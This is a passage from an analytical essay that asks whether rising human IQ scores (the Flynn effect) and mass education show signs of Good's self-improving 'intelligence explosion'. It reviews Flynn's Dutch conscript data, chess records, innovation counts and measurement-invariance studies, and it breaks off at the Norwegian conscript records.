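# Rising human test scores and mass education as evidence about self-improving intelligence

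## The argument and what would count as a test

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a system able to improve its own intelligence does so at an accelerating pace, with each gain making the next one easier. Writers on the subject usually have machines in mind, but humans have already been through a long rise in measured intelligence. Over the twentieth century, schooling spread, diets improved, average scores on intelligence tests climbed by a standard deviation or more in many countries, and the number of trained researchers multiplied. If making researchers more able sets off accelerating progress, some trace of it should appear in that history. Sceptics have cited this history against the hypothesis, and a few enthusiasts have cited it in favour.

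### Good's argument

The hypothesis goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

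The argument doesn't require the designer to be a machine. A mind good enough at improving minds produces a better one, which is also a better improver, so the process repeats and speeds up. The speeding up is harder to accept than the repetition, for a reason given by a commenter called antigonus on the forum LessWrong, under a post by lukeprog (2011), *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. Let f(x, y) be the time a mind of intelligence x needs to engineer a mind of intelligence y. For any fixed y, cleverer designers presumably finish sooner, so f falls as x rises. But an explosion requires f(x, x+1) to fall as x rises, and there the target rises with the designer. In antigonus's example, f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²), a cleverer designer reaches any given target faster, yet a single step up from x takes time e^(2x+1). Improvement therefore continues, but each step takes about seven times as long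 as the one before it.

Another commenter in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, DanielLC, reduced the question to one number, which is how much more intelligence each added unit lets you produce. If each added point lets you produce half a point more, an initial gain of one point grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points and stops there. If the number stays above one, each gain is larger than the last. Nobody in the thread knew the value of this number, the feedback strength. DanielLC gave even odds that it exceeds one. A third commenter, jsteinhardt, objected that not knowing a number doesn't make the odds fifty-fifty.

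### The human record as an objection

In October 2000, members of a mailing list were speculating about how quickly a self-improving mind would grow. Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Re: Intelligence increase*, "We actually do have data on this!" He meant the rise in human test scores, which looked to him like a straight line on a graph. In another exchange on the list, Hanson added that computer aids had made engineers effectively smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Their design tasks had become harder over the same period. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2013), gave a general reason to look at cases like these, which is that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does.

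François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the best-known version of the objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes it passage by passage, along with a rebuttal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chollet held that the human ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and the institutions of science. He argued that people have long used these tools to make better tools, and that this self-improving loop has produced only "measurably linear" progress. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster in 2017 than in 1920. He blamed bottlenecks. As knowledge accumulates, training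 takes longer, specialists know narrower fields, and communication between the parts of the system offsets the gains.

The quoted passages contain no measurement to support the word "measurably". The claim comes from an earlier essay, Chollet (2012), *The Singularity is not coming*, which relies on a general impression. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then, it seems, grew tenfold every 50 years, while understanding of the world grew roughly linearly. To explain the mismatch, Chollet ran a small simulation in which a field holds a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the set of discoveries that has the most impact and takes no more than 100 units of effort in total. On average, the first researcher collected 801 units of impact,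 the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interpreted this as an exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing effort only offsets exponentially growing difficulty. By the same reasoning, he expected a self-improving AI to stagnate unless someone kept giving it exponentially more resources.

His own figures do not fit an exponential decline well. The second researcher finds 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third finds 79 per cent as much as the second, whereas an exponential decline would keep that ratio constant. The model also guarantees some decline, because early researchers take the best of a finite pool. Chollet conceded that with an unlimited pool, progress would be proportional to effort. Still, the observation behind the model, that a great many more scientists have not obviously produced proportionately more science, deserves to be taken seriously and tested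 against data.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 essay for the New Yorker, he asked what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. A person with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise someone from 300 to 350, who would then solve the harder problem of getting to 400, and so on. If intelligence worked like that, Chiang argued, we should see successes at the bottom of the scale, where the problem is easier. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has been able to raise anyone from 70 to 100.

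Chiang argued that the stock of cognitive tools does improve recursively, from double-entry bookkeeping to Cartesian coordinates, because each tool helps people invent more powerful ones. This improvement happens to a civilisation, not to the individuals in it. Chiang did not claim to have proved an intelligence explosion impossible, only that nobody has given a good reason to believe in one.

Chollet and Chiang reach the same conclusion but disagree on the facts. Chollet describes progress as linear, and his whole case depends on there being no acceleration. Chiang wrote that the rate of innovation is increasing and will keep increasing, and was willing to call this a technological explosion, driven by billions of people with better tools. Chiang's case depends instead on a passing remark that people have better tools "even though we aren't more intelligent than we used to be." Choe Lab's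 *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) quotes the paragraph containing this remark. A century of test results gives reason to question whether the remark is true.

### IQ, norming and the Flynn effect

An IQ test is a collection of tasks such as defining words, doing arithmetic and completing patterns. Before publishing one, its makers give it to a large, representative sample of a population. They then scale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread, is 15 points. Psychologists call this norming. About two-thirds of the sample score between 85 and 115, and roughly one person in 44 scores above 130. An IQ score therefore shows how a person did relative to the sample. Because the scale has no true zero, a person who scores 120 is not a fifth more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

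That limits what anyone can infer from a graph of IQ over time. A doubled IQ, for example, has no meaning on a scale that only ranks people. This is a problem for a calculation by Hanson, who tried treating the rise as exponential and tied it to the growth of population and world output. He calculated that IQ would double every 1.4 or 4 years once computers, doubling in capacity every two years, did most of the world's thinking. His simpler remark that the line looks straight has a milder form of the same problem. Equal steps in IQ are equal fractions of the spread among people in the norming sample, but they may not be equal amounts of reasoning power. Scores could therefore rise in a straight line while the growth of ability sped up or slowed down.

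People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as vocabulary and rotating shapes in the head. Statisticians summarise this tendency in a single quantity called the general factor, or g. Many psychologists consider g the closest the tests come to measuring intelligence in the everyday sense. Someone who practises one type of puzzle will score higher on it without improving at much else. The same could happen across a population, so a rise in average IQ may reflect a rise in g, a rise in some narrower skills, or more familiarity with tests.

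The rise in scores came to light when test-makers updated their norms. When they draw a new sample and also give it the old test, it almost always averages above 100 on the old norms. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* reports that James Flynn found gains of about 0.3 points a year in data from more than two dozen countries. Flynn's 1987 paper on fourteen nations had made the pattern hard to ignore, and, according to a book review by Cosma Shalizi, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein later named it the Flynn effect. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that Americans of 1932 would have averaged about 80 by the norms of 1997. At 0.3 points a year, scores rise thirty points in a century, so an average person in 1900 would score around 70 by the standards of 2000.

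Chiang said nobody had ever raised a person's score from 70 to 100. Judging by scores alone, whole populations made that 30-point gain in the twentieth century. Chiang can fairly answer that no genius caused this by solving a puzzle, and that the gains came between generations, not within an adult's lifetime. He might also doubt that the scores measure what they seem to. But he cannot assume that only the tools improved. If people improved too, a feedback loop through human ability may have been at work, and one can ask how strong it was.

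### An explosion already under way?

Some people think the same history is itself the intelligence explosion. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, argued in his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that an explosion can start without Good's ultraintelligent machine. In his view, any intelligent system that can modify its own workings can start one, and people together with their machines already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and software takes over one part of programming after another. In the 2011 thread, Tyler wrote that the explosion had been in progress for a long time. A commenter called gwern took this as a claim about the Flynn effect and asked what made Tyler think scores were still rising in well-off populations. Tyler conceded that the Flynn effect would not last forever, and said he mainly meant the "effective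 intelligence" of people plus computers, which had also long been increasing and would eventually dominate.

The problem with this reading is that it doesn't specify a rate of improvement. Chollet doesn't specify one either, so he can agree that civilisation has been improving itself for ages and still draw the opposite conclusion. If any process in which improvements help to produce further improvements counts as an intelligence explosion, then one has been going on since the first stone tools, and no finding about test scores could count against it. (Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Chollet's use of "self-improving".) Good's hypothesis is about acceleration, so the human record bears on it only to the extent that it can show whether gains in ability brought about further and larger gains.

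### Three links

For the twentieth-century rise to have set off a process of Good's kind, three things had to be true:

1. Better schooling, nutrition and health raised people's real ability, and not merely their test scores.
2. Higher ability produced more discovery.
3. Discovery raised ability again, for instance through better medicine, better teaching or a richer economy that kept children in school for longer.

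The loop stops if any of its three links is missing. The first is missing if scores rose but ability did not, and the second if abler people made no more discoveries than their grandparents. The third is missing if the discoveries led to faster cars and better televisions but had no effect on the next generation's minds, in which case the result is ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson on the mailing list amounted to saying that the third link had never existed, because the Flynn effect had improved brains without improving whatever process was improving them.

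All three links must be strong as well as real. Suppose that a one-point gain in average ability leads, through extra discoveries, to a further gain of 0.3 points in the next generation. Every link holds, but the gains shrink with each generation and add up to only about 1.4 points. The feedback would also be slow, because children take about twenty-five years to grow up and start making discoveries, so a century has room for about four rounds. Even if each one-point gain led to a further 1.2 points, well above the level needed for explosive growth, the gain per generation would only double over the century. Wars, changes of test and shifts in who sat the tests could easily hide that.

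The lack of an acceleration does not, on its own, show which link failed. We would see no acceleration if scores rose without a real gain in ability, if the gains were real but went to people who were never going to do research, or if discovery did little to raise ability. Hanson raises another possibility, that abler researchers did discover more than their predecessors would have, but the remaining problems got harder at about the same rate. Economists allow for this when they write technological growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In that case the second link held, but we could not see it in the total rate of progress. An acceleration would be just as ambiguous, because progress can also speed up when a growing population supplies more researchers of unchanged ability.

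Totals for a whole country or century are therefore a weak test. Cases that isolate one link provide better evidence. For the first link, researchers can use natural experiments, in which a change reaches some people but not similar others, to estimate what the change did to ability. For example, a government may require an extra year of schooling in some districts before others, or iodine may be added to salt, which matters most where the soil had the least iodine. For the second link, records that match inventors to their test scores or schooling can show whether abler or better-taught people invent more. The third link is the hardest to isolate because one generation's discoveries reach almost everyone in the next, leaving few people for comparison.

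## Dutch conscripts and the missing renaissance

More tests can't easily settle whether schooling and better diets raised people's real ability or only their test scores. James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, looked instead for effects outside the tests. In his 1987 paper on fourteen nations, he picked out the Netherlands, which had a very large and well-documented gain in scores. He reasoned that if young Dutch people had really become that much more intelligent, the country should be full of new discoveries. He found no sign of this and concluded that intelligence had not risen along with the scores. If he was right, we can learn little about an intelligence explosion from the twentieth century, because the people who make discoveries did not become much more able.

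### Why the Dutch data were hard to dismiss

Flynn had already used 73 studies, in which the same people took an older and a newer test, to calculate that white Americans gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978. He recounts in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, wanted stronger evidence. Jensen asked for data on whole populations, because samples might be unrepresentative, and for a test that had stayed the same for decades. He wanted the people tested to be old enough to have reached their peak, in case children were only maturing earlier. He also asked for tests that depended little on schooling, on which he expected no gains.

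Flynn wrote to every country that had military testing. He recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007) that the Dutch results arrived on a Saturday in November 1984 as "a bombshell in my letterbox". Almost every Dutch man went before the draft board at about 18 and took the same 40-item version of Raven's Progressive Matrices.

Each puzzle in the test shows a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, and the person has to work out the pattern's rule to find the missing piece. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that a stripe continues across the page. In a hard one, the shapes might rotate along each row while their number grows down each column. The puzzles require no vocabulary or arithmetic. John Raven published the test in 1938. He was a student of Charles Spearman, who first proposed the general factor, or g. Neisser (1997), in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*, called the test the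 accepted best measure of g.

With the 1952 average for Dutch conscripts set at 100, the 1982 average was 121, a rise of about seven points a decade. Conscripts in Belgium and Israel gained 18 to 20 points in a generation, and Norwegians gained at a similar rate until 1968. The largest gains were on tests that owe little to schooling, where Jensen and Flynn had both expected negligible gains.

If one norming sample happens to contain more good students than the last, scores appear to rise even if the population hasn't changed. A draft board avoids this problem by testing almost all young men. The Dutch data leave out women, but Israel drafts both sexes, and Flynn later found virtually the same gains there in men and women.

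### Flynn's calculation

IQ scores roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so a modest shift in the average greatly changes the share of people with extreme scores. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, 2.27 per cent of people score above 130 and 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500, score above 150. Flynn moved the whole curve up by 20 points without changing its width. A score of 130 is then two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average, and 25.25 per cent of people exceed it. A score of 150 is two standard deviations above the average, and 2.27 per cent exceed it. Among 100,000 young men, the number scoring above 150 by 1952 standards rises from about 40 to about 2,270.

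If the number of highly gifted people in the Netherlands had grown more than fiftyfold, the country should have been enjoying what Flynn called "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked." He searched periodicals from the Netherlands and from France, another of his fourteen nations, and found no mention of a surge in genius or scientific discovery. He also found that patents were being granted at 60 to 65 per cent of their 1960s rate.

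Flynn concluded that the matrices test measures a correlate of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. This correlate is a kind of abstract problem-solving that tends to go with intelligence but can rise without it. Jensen's analogy of measuring people's height by their shadows shows how this could happen. At any one moment, the tallest person casts the longest shadow, so the method ranks everyone correctly. But shadows are longer in the evening than at noon, so comparing measurements from the two times would make the whole population seem to have grown.

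### Who gained the points

The calculation depends on Flynn's assumption that everyone's scores rose equally, from the slowest to the brightest. Suppose instead that the average rises from 100 to 110 while the standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 12, because people at the bottom catch up. A score of 150 used to be 50 points above the average, or 3.33 standard deviations. It is now 40 points above, which is also 3.33 standard deviations, so the share of people who exceed it is unchanged. The share above 160 has halved. The average person could therefore be considerably more capable without any increase in potential Einsteins.

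| Share scoring above | Average 100, SD 15 | Average 120, SD 15 (Flynn's assumption) | Average 110, SD 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.27% | 25.25% | 4.8% |
| 140 | 0.38% | 9.1% | 0.62% |
| 150 | 0.04% | 2.27% | 0.04% |

Something very close to this happened in Denmark. In *A long-term rise and recent decline in intelligence test performance*, Teasdale and Owen (2005) analysed the scores of 549,149 Danish men tested by the draft board between 1959 and 2004, on a test unchanged since 1957. On the board's nine-band scale, the average rose from 4.67 in 1959 to 5.94 at its peak in 1998, while the standard deviation fell from 2.02 to 1.58. In IQ terms, the average rose by about 9 points and the standard deviation fell from 15 to just under 12. The share of men in the two lowest bands fell from 15.6 to 2.8 per cent, while the share in the two highest rose only from 8.4 to 14.4 per cent. If the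 whole curve had moved up without narrowing, about 22 per cent would have reached the top two bands.

A test that is too easy can produce the same narrowing, because the best performers have no room to improve. Teasdale and Owen thought this unlikely in Denmark. A man had to solve more than 53 of the 78 problems to reach the top two bands, and the share who did so was always below 15 per cent. They credited the rise at the bottom to post-war changes in Danish education, including earlier school starts, later leaving and more help for children with special needs. The top two bands begin at an IQ of roughly 120, so the Danish figures can't show what happened to the top one in 2,500 men.

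The pattern in Spain looks similar. Colom, Lluis-Font and Andrés-Pueyo (2005), in *The generational intelligence gains are caused by decreasing variance*, compared two large groups of children tested 30 years apart. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, the average rose by 9.7 points, with nearly all of the gain in the lower half of scores. Colom and his colleagues took this as support for the view that better nutrition caused the gains, since it should most help children who had been underfed.

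American evidence points the other way. In *The Flynn effect puzzle*, Wai and Putallaz (2011) analysed about 1.7 million scores from able children who took tests between 1981 and 2010. Some were twelve- and thirteen-year-olds who took the SAT and ACT, university admissions tests written for people several years older, on which even bright children are unlikely to reach the maximum score. Scores in the top 5 per cent rose about as fast as those in the general population, which suggested to Wai and Putallaz that scores are rising at every level of ability.

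But most of that gain was in mathematics, and the children may simply have learned the material sooner. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn points out that American gains in school mathematics at younger ages had vanished by the final year of high school. The top 5 per cent is also a far larger group than the one in Flynn's calculation. In *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages*, Platt, Keyes and colleagues (2019) studied 10,000 American adolescents and questioned whether scores rise at the same rate at every level of ability, even within the United States.

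So the assumption of a uniform shift fails in at least two European countries and may hold in America. What would a Danish sort of narrowing do to Flynn's Dutch prediction? If the Dutch average rose by 20 points while the standard deviation fell to 12, the share above 150 would be 0.62 per cent. That is much less than 2.27 per cent, but still about fifteen times the share in 1952. To cancel the increase completely, the standard deviation would have had to fall to 9. The counterexample therefore disposes of the argument for a country that gained ten points and only weakens it for the Netherlands. (All these figures lean on the normal curve far from the average, where a 40-item test can't check it. The Danish scores fell away faster at the top than a normal curve does.)

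### Could anyone have noticed?

Flynn's argument also works only if his indicators could detect a renaissance. Robert Howard, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, doubted that they could. In *Searching the real world for signs of rising population intelligence* (2001), he wondered whether gifted children are newsworthy enough for the press to record an increase in their number. Journalists would also struggle to notice a gradual rise, because they report discoveries one at a time and few of them remember the past well enough to compare it with the present.

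Patents can at least be counted, but the counts are weak evidence for either side because they depend on much besides inventiveness. Since 1978 inventors have been able to apply to the European Patent Office for protection in several countries at once, which alone would reduce the number of patents national offices grant. The trend also depends on the country chosen and on whose patents are counted. Howard reports that American patents rose from 48,871 in 1963 to 121,697 in 1996, faster than world population, but that total includes patents granted to foreign inventors. The psychologists Fernand Gobet, Guillermo Campitelli and Andrew Waters reanalysed Howard's figures in *Rise of Human Intelligence* and found a slight decline in patents granted to Americans per head of population.

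Also, a renaissance that depended on the Dutch men who scored so well in 1982 could hardly have shown up in the patent counts of the 1980s. Those men were born in 1964, so they were 23 when Flynn published and did not turn 40 until 2004. An inventor who was 45 in 1985 had faced the draft board around 1958, when the average had risen by only about 4 points. A rise of that size multiplies the share of people scoring above 150 by about two and a half, not fifty.

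This defence is weaker if scores were already rising before 1952. Neisser thought they were, and by extrapolating backwards he estimated the Dutch gain since the 1930s at about 35 points. If he was right, the inventors of the 1980s had scored much higher than those of the 1960s, and Flynn's comparison was fair. The draft board's figures don't go back far enough to show whether he was.

Howard gives further reasons why greater ability might not lead to more discoveries. Intelligence may matter in science only up to an IQ of about 120, above which motivation, creativity and opportunity count for more. Able people may also choose careers outside academia. Between 1945 and 1969, members of Phi Beta Kappa, an American society for top students, chose business, law and medicine over academic careers by 1.2 to one, and in the 1970s the ratio was five to one. Finally, a field may run out of easy problems,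 a possibility Hanson also raised.

Each of these is plausible, and together they could hide a doubling or even a tripling of inventive ability, but hardly a fiftyfold increase in the number of people able to do first-rate science. Flynn's evidence makes a transformation on that scale very unlikely, but it is too coarse to rule out a smaller real gain.

By 1999 Flynn had tired of arguing about patents and argued from everyday life instead. He imagined a woman with an IQ of 110 who taught in the Netherlands for 30 years. If the rise in scores reflected a real rise in intelligence, she would have been brighter than 75 per cent of her senior students in 1952, on a par with her students in 1967, and duller than 75 per cent of them by 1982. "Has that really been the career experience of Dutch teachers?" he asked.

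Howard put much the same question to real teachers. He asked principals of state high schools around Sydney to pass a questionnaire to staff who had taught since 1979 or earlier, and received 306 usable replies. About 74 per cent of the teachers thought their pupils' general intelligence had stayed the same, and only 10 per cent thought it had increased. However, 64 per cent saw an increase in practical ability, or "street-smartness". The replies came from only a third of the schools he approached, and at three points a decade the pupils would have gained only about six points, which a teacher could easily miss. Sixty-five per cent also thought pupils had become less motivated, and teachers may well mistake boredom for low intelligence. Still, Flynn had rested his case on this comparison, and the teachers' answers mostly matched his expectations.

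### Younger chess masters

Howard's own case for a real rise began with chess. The rules have not changed, players of all ages compete against one another, and the international federation has published ratings based on results since 1970. If each generation is abler than the last, young players should beat their elders sooner. That seemed to be happening, as Howard (1999), in *Preliminary real-world evidence that average human intelligence really is rising*, found that the median age of the top 50 players fell from 38 in the 1970s to 29 in 1995.

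In the 2001 paper, Howard added more evidence from chess. Bobby Fischer earned the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, at 15 and a half, and his record stood until 1991. Other players then broke the record repeatedly, lowering it to 13 years and 10 months by 1999. Teenagers made up 2.8 per cent of new grandmasters in the 1970s and about 15 per cent in the 1990s. The standard of play also improved. The grandmaster John Nunn used a chess program to search for serious errors in two elite tournaments, from 1911 and 1993, and found far fewer in the later one.

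Gobet and colleagues pointed out that the timing doesn't fit, because test scores had been rising at a fairly steady rate since long before 1970. With a steady rise, a player of 25 has the same advantage over a player of 40 in every decade, so the typical age of the best players should stay constant. For that age to fall, the young must have gained an extra advantage around 1970 or later, and nobody has found an acceleration in test scores that would explain one. Howard answered that ability might need to reach a "critical mass" before it showed. He also allowed that it might set up "cascading feedback loops", which would be relevant to an intelligence explosion. But he offered no independent way to tell when ability had reached critical mass, so a rise at almost any date would fit his idea.

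Meanwhile, chess itself had changed a great deal. ChessBase, the first widely used computer database of games, came out in 1987, shortly before the run of age records, and let a teenager study an opponent's past games in an afternoon. Children also began playing earlier. Two of the record-breakers started at 4 and two at 7, while leading players of earlier generations had started at about 10 on average. ChessBase holds 153 tournaments from the first decade of the twentieth century and 8,120 from the 1990s. More prize money allowed more young players to turn professional, whereas most earlier grandmasters had trained for another occupation. Organisers also shortened thinking time and abolished overnight adjournments, which favours youth over experience.

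Growth in the number of players may account for much of the rest. About 600 chess players had an international rating of 2200 or more in 1971, and about 18,000 did in 2001. The best member of a large group tends to be better than the best member of a small one, even if the two groups are equally able on average. The best of 600 people drawn at random from a normal distribution will typically be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 18,000 about 4.0. An increase in the number of children playing chess would therefore lead to younger record-holders even if nobody's intelligence changed.

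Gobet and his co-authors also questioned whether adult chess skill depends much on intelligence. Studies had found a link in children, but they knew of none in which stronger adult players outscored weaker ones on a psychometric test. When Waters, Gobet and another colleague gave British masters and grandmasters a visual memory and spatial task, they did no better than amateurs.

Howard looked at other games partly to rule out explanations peculiar to chess. In bridge, the record age for reaching the American rank of life master fell from 23 in 1939 to 10 in 1994, but world championship winners got younger and then older again in the 1990s. Winners of the main Japanese titles in go, a board game of pure strategy, got younger between the 1960s and the 1970s and then somewhat older. A general rise in intelligence should have moved ages in all three games in the same direction for as long as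 it lasted. Howard blamed the way bridge and go are organised, which is plausible for go, where established professionals control entry. But the way chess is organised could then also explain why its top players got younger.

His figures on science have a similar weakness, because they don't show whether scientists became more able or only more numerous. The number of scientific journal articles grew enormously between 1955 and 1997, but so did the number of authors, and articles per author fell from 0.967 a year to 0.771. Teamwork explains some of that fall, since a paper with five authors counts as one article but adds five names to the list of authors. Pressure to publish raises the ratio by encouraging researchers to split one result into several papers.

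Armstrong and Woodley (2014) nonetheless cite the chess and bridge prodigies, along with the teachers' view of practical ability, as signs that some abilities really rose and that the Flynn effect is more than a change in attitudes to tests. This modest claim may be correct, but the games give it little support, because changes in practice, organisation and the number of players would have produced younger champions anyway.

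### Innovation counts since 1455

In *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, Michael Woodley (2012) had earlier attempted a much longer comparison. He compared the rate of innovation in each decade from the fifteenth century onwards with the Flynn effect and with an estimate of what he called genotypic IQ, the intelligence people would show if they all grew up in the best possible environment. Genotypic IQ correlated with innovation at about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The Flynn effect correlated closely with national wealth but, Woodley concluded, "only minimally influences innovation rates". He thought genetic intelligence in the West had been declining since about 1850, because less intelligent people were having more children, and that innovation had declined with it.

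If the result were sound, it would support Flynn with five centuries of data. But in slides for a bioinformatics journal club, Lauris Kaplinski (2013) described a problem with how Woodley built the series. The innovations come from a list of 7,198 important events in science and technology that Jonathan Huebner published in 2005. A second list, by Charles Murray, agrees with it fairly well up to 1950, so the count doesn't rest on Huebner's judgment alone. However, Woodley divided the number of events by world population, which roughly quadrupled in the twentieth century. Much of that growth was in countries where few people had the schooling or equipment to do research. Innovations per head would therefore have fallen even if every working scientist had been as productive as before.

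Nobody measured genotypic IQ either. No tests exist from before the late nineteenth century, so Woodley took the rise from a computer model of natural selection, which puts Europeans at about 97 in 1455. He then extrapolated a fall from a peak in 1850, which he set at 109.5 in one version and about 105 in another. The resulting curve rises once and falls once, as does the innovation rate, which peaks in 1873. Two curves of that shape will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. The 56 decades provide less evidence than 56 independent observations would, because neighbouring decades resemble each other and Woodley filled in some values by interpolation. He did check whether the relationship held within shorter periods, but those checks still relied on modelled values of genotypic IQ.

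The genetic thesis is heavily contested. Early in the twentieth century, people who worried about the birth rates of the less intelligent predicted that IQ would fall by 1 to 1.5 points a decade, but it rose. Woodley replies that better environments masked the loss. Where scores have fallen recently, though, genes don't seem to be the reason. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* explains that in Norway both the rise and the later fall appear among brothers, who have the same parents.

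Woodley had no measurements of the Flynn effect for most of his period, so he assumed a gain of 3 points a decade that ended in 2000. A series that rises throughout the twentieth century cannot match an innovation rate that peaks in 1873 and then falls, however much ability contributes to discovery. His finding that score gains hardly affect innovation therefore depends heavily on the steady gain he assumed and on his decision to divide innovations by world population.

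## What the rising scores measured

IQ test results are more detailed than patents, chess ratings and lists of inventions, which are too coarse to show whether a population became more capable. An IQ is usually an average over several very different tasks. Scores on some of those tasks rose much faster than scores on others, which gives a clue to what changed.

### Uneven gains

In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. They calculated separate rates of gain for four kinds of score.

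| Kind of score | What the test asks for | Gain in IQ points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning that needs almost no prior knowledge, such as continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 or completing one of Raven's matrices | 0.41 |
| Spatial | Rotating objects in the mind | 0.30 |
| Full-scale | An average over a battery of different subtests | 0.28 |
| Crystallised | Knowledge, such as the meaning of a word or the capital of a country | 0.21 |

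Over fifty years, these rates add up to about 20 points on fluid tests and 10 on crystallised ones. The rise was also less steady than the linear rise Hanson had in mind. Full-scale scores rose by 0.8 points a decade early in the century, 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 after that.

The gains were much larger on some tests than on others, which should not have happened if people had simply become more intelligent. A generation with more general ability than its parents should do better on every test, and its lead should be largest on the tests that correlate most strongly with the general factor of intelligence (those with the highest "g loadings").

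Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains tended to be larger on tests with lower g loadings. They classed crystallised tests as having the highest loadings and fluid tests as having the lowest, and concluded that the gains were not gains in g. But psychologists disagree about that ranking. If Neisser was right that Raven's matrices, a fluid test, has a high g loading, the largest gains came where a rise in g would have produced them.

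Flynn's comparison avoids this dispute. American children have taken the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children since 1947, and over 55 years their scores rose by 24 points on its Similarities subtest, which asks what two things have in common. Their scores on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information (general knowledge) rose by only about three. Similarities and Information have nearly the same g loading, yet the gain on Similarities was twelve times as large. A rise in g alone can't produce that difference, however one ranks the tests.

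More schooling doesn't obviously explain the large gains on fluid tests, since what schools teach directly is vocabulary, arithmetic and facts. Pietschnig and Voracek had little doubt that education contributed to rising scores, but they did not think it could account for these gains.

### Measurement invariance

Higher test scores show that one cohort is abler than another only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It means that people of equal ability have the same expected score regardless of cohort.

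Suppose a test has three parts: matrices, word meanings and arithmetic. In 1960, an 18-year-old of average general ability scores 20 points on each. Being one standard deviation higher in general ability adds 4 points on matrices, 3 on word meanings and 3 on arithmetic. By 1990, general ability hasn't changed, but everyone has grown up with puzzle books full of matrix-like patterns, and this practice adds 4 points on matrices.

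| Average score | Matrices | Words | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 cohort | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1990 cohort, same ability plus practice | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 1990 cohort, if ability had really risen by one standard deviation | 24 | 23 | 23 |

On matrices alone, the 1990 cohort looks one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, more able than the 1960 cohort. The other two columns show that this is wrong, because a real rise in ability would have lifted those scores to 23. The matrices test is misleading only for comparisons with 1960. Everyone in the 1990 cohort gained the same 4 points, so the test still ranks them correctly and correlates with the other tests as strongly as before.

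Nobody can observe general ability directly, so researchers estimate it by fitting a statistical model to the scores. They then check for invariance in stages:

1. The same subtests must depend on the same underlying factors in every cohort.
2. The loadings must be equal, so that a standard deviation of ability is worth the same number of points (here 4, 3 and 3) in each.
3. The intercepts must be equal, meaning that a person of a given ability starts from the same score in each. The puzzle-book cohort fails here, because its matrices scores start from 24 and not 20.

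At each stage the researcher forces the model to use the same numbers for all cohorts and checks whether it can still reproduce the real scores. If it can't, the difference between the cohorts' averages isn't simply a difference in ability. (A stricter version also requires the part of each score that has nothing to do with the factor to vary by the same amount.)

Practice is only one way to break the condition. People may also become readier to guess on multiple-choice tests, and studies that Pietschnig and Voracek reviewed suggest that guessing explains part of the gains. It can't explain all of them, because scores were rising before such tests became common. Motivation also affects scores. In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind*, a review of Flynn's book *What Is Intelligence?*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers spent fifteen minutes leading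 either left-handed or right-handed students to expect better rewards for their abilities. The favoured group scored about 7 IQ points higher on Raven's matrices, roughly what a population gains in two decades.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic check for invariance between generations. It analysed new Dutch data from an adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed published results from Estonia and Denmark. Invariance failed because on some subtests, though not all, the scores of people with equal estimated ability differed by a constant amount depending on their cohort, as in the puzzle-book example.

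Individual questions can also become easier or harder over time. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* compared the questions shared by the 1989, 1999 and 2009 French versions of the Wechsler adult scale and found that more than half had changed in difficulty or in some other statistical property. Most of the changes were small, but together they noticeably affected scores.

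### The Norwegian conscripts

Comparisons like these usually involve a few points in time, different editions of a test, or samples that may not match. Norway's conscript records have none of these problems. The armed forces have tested young men every year since the 1950s, most of them in the year they turned 18. The battery consists of figure matrices similar to Raven's, a mathematics test, and a word similarities test that is closer to a vocabulary test than to Wechsler's Similarities subtest.

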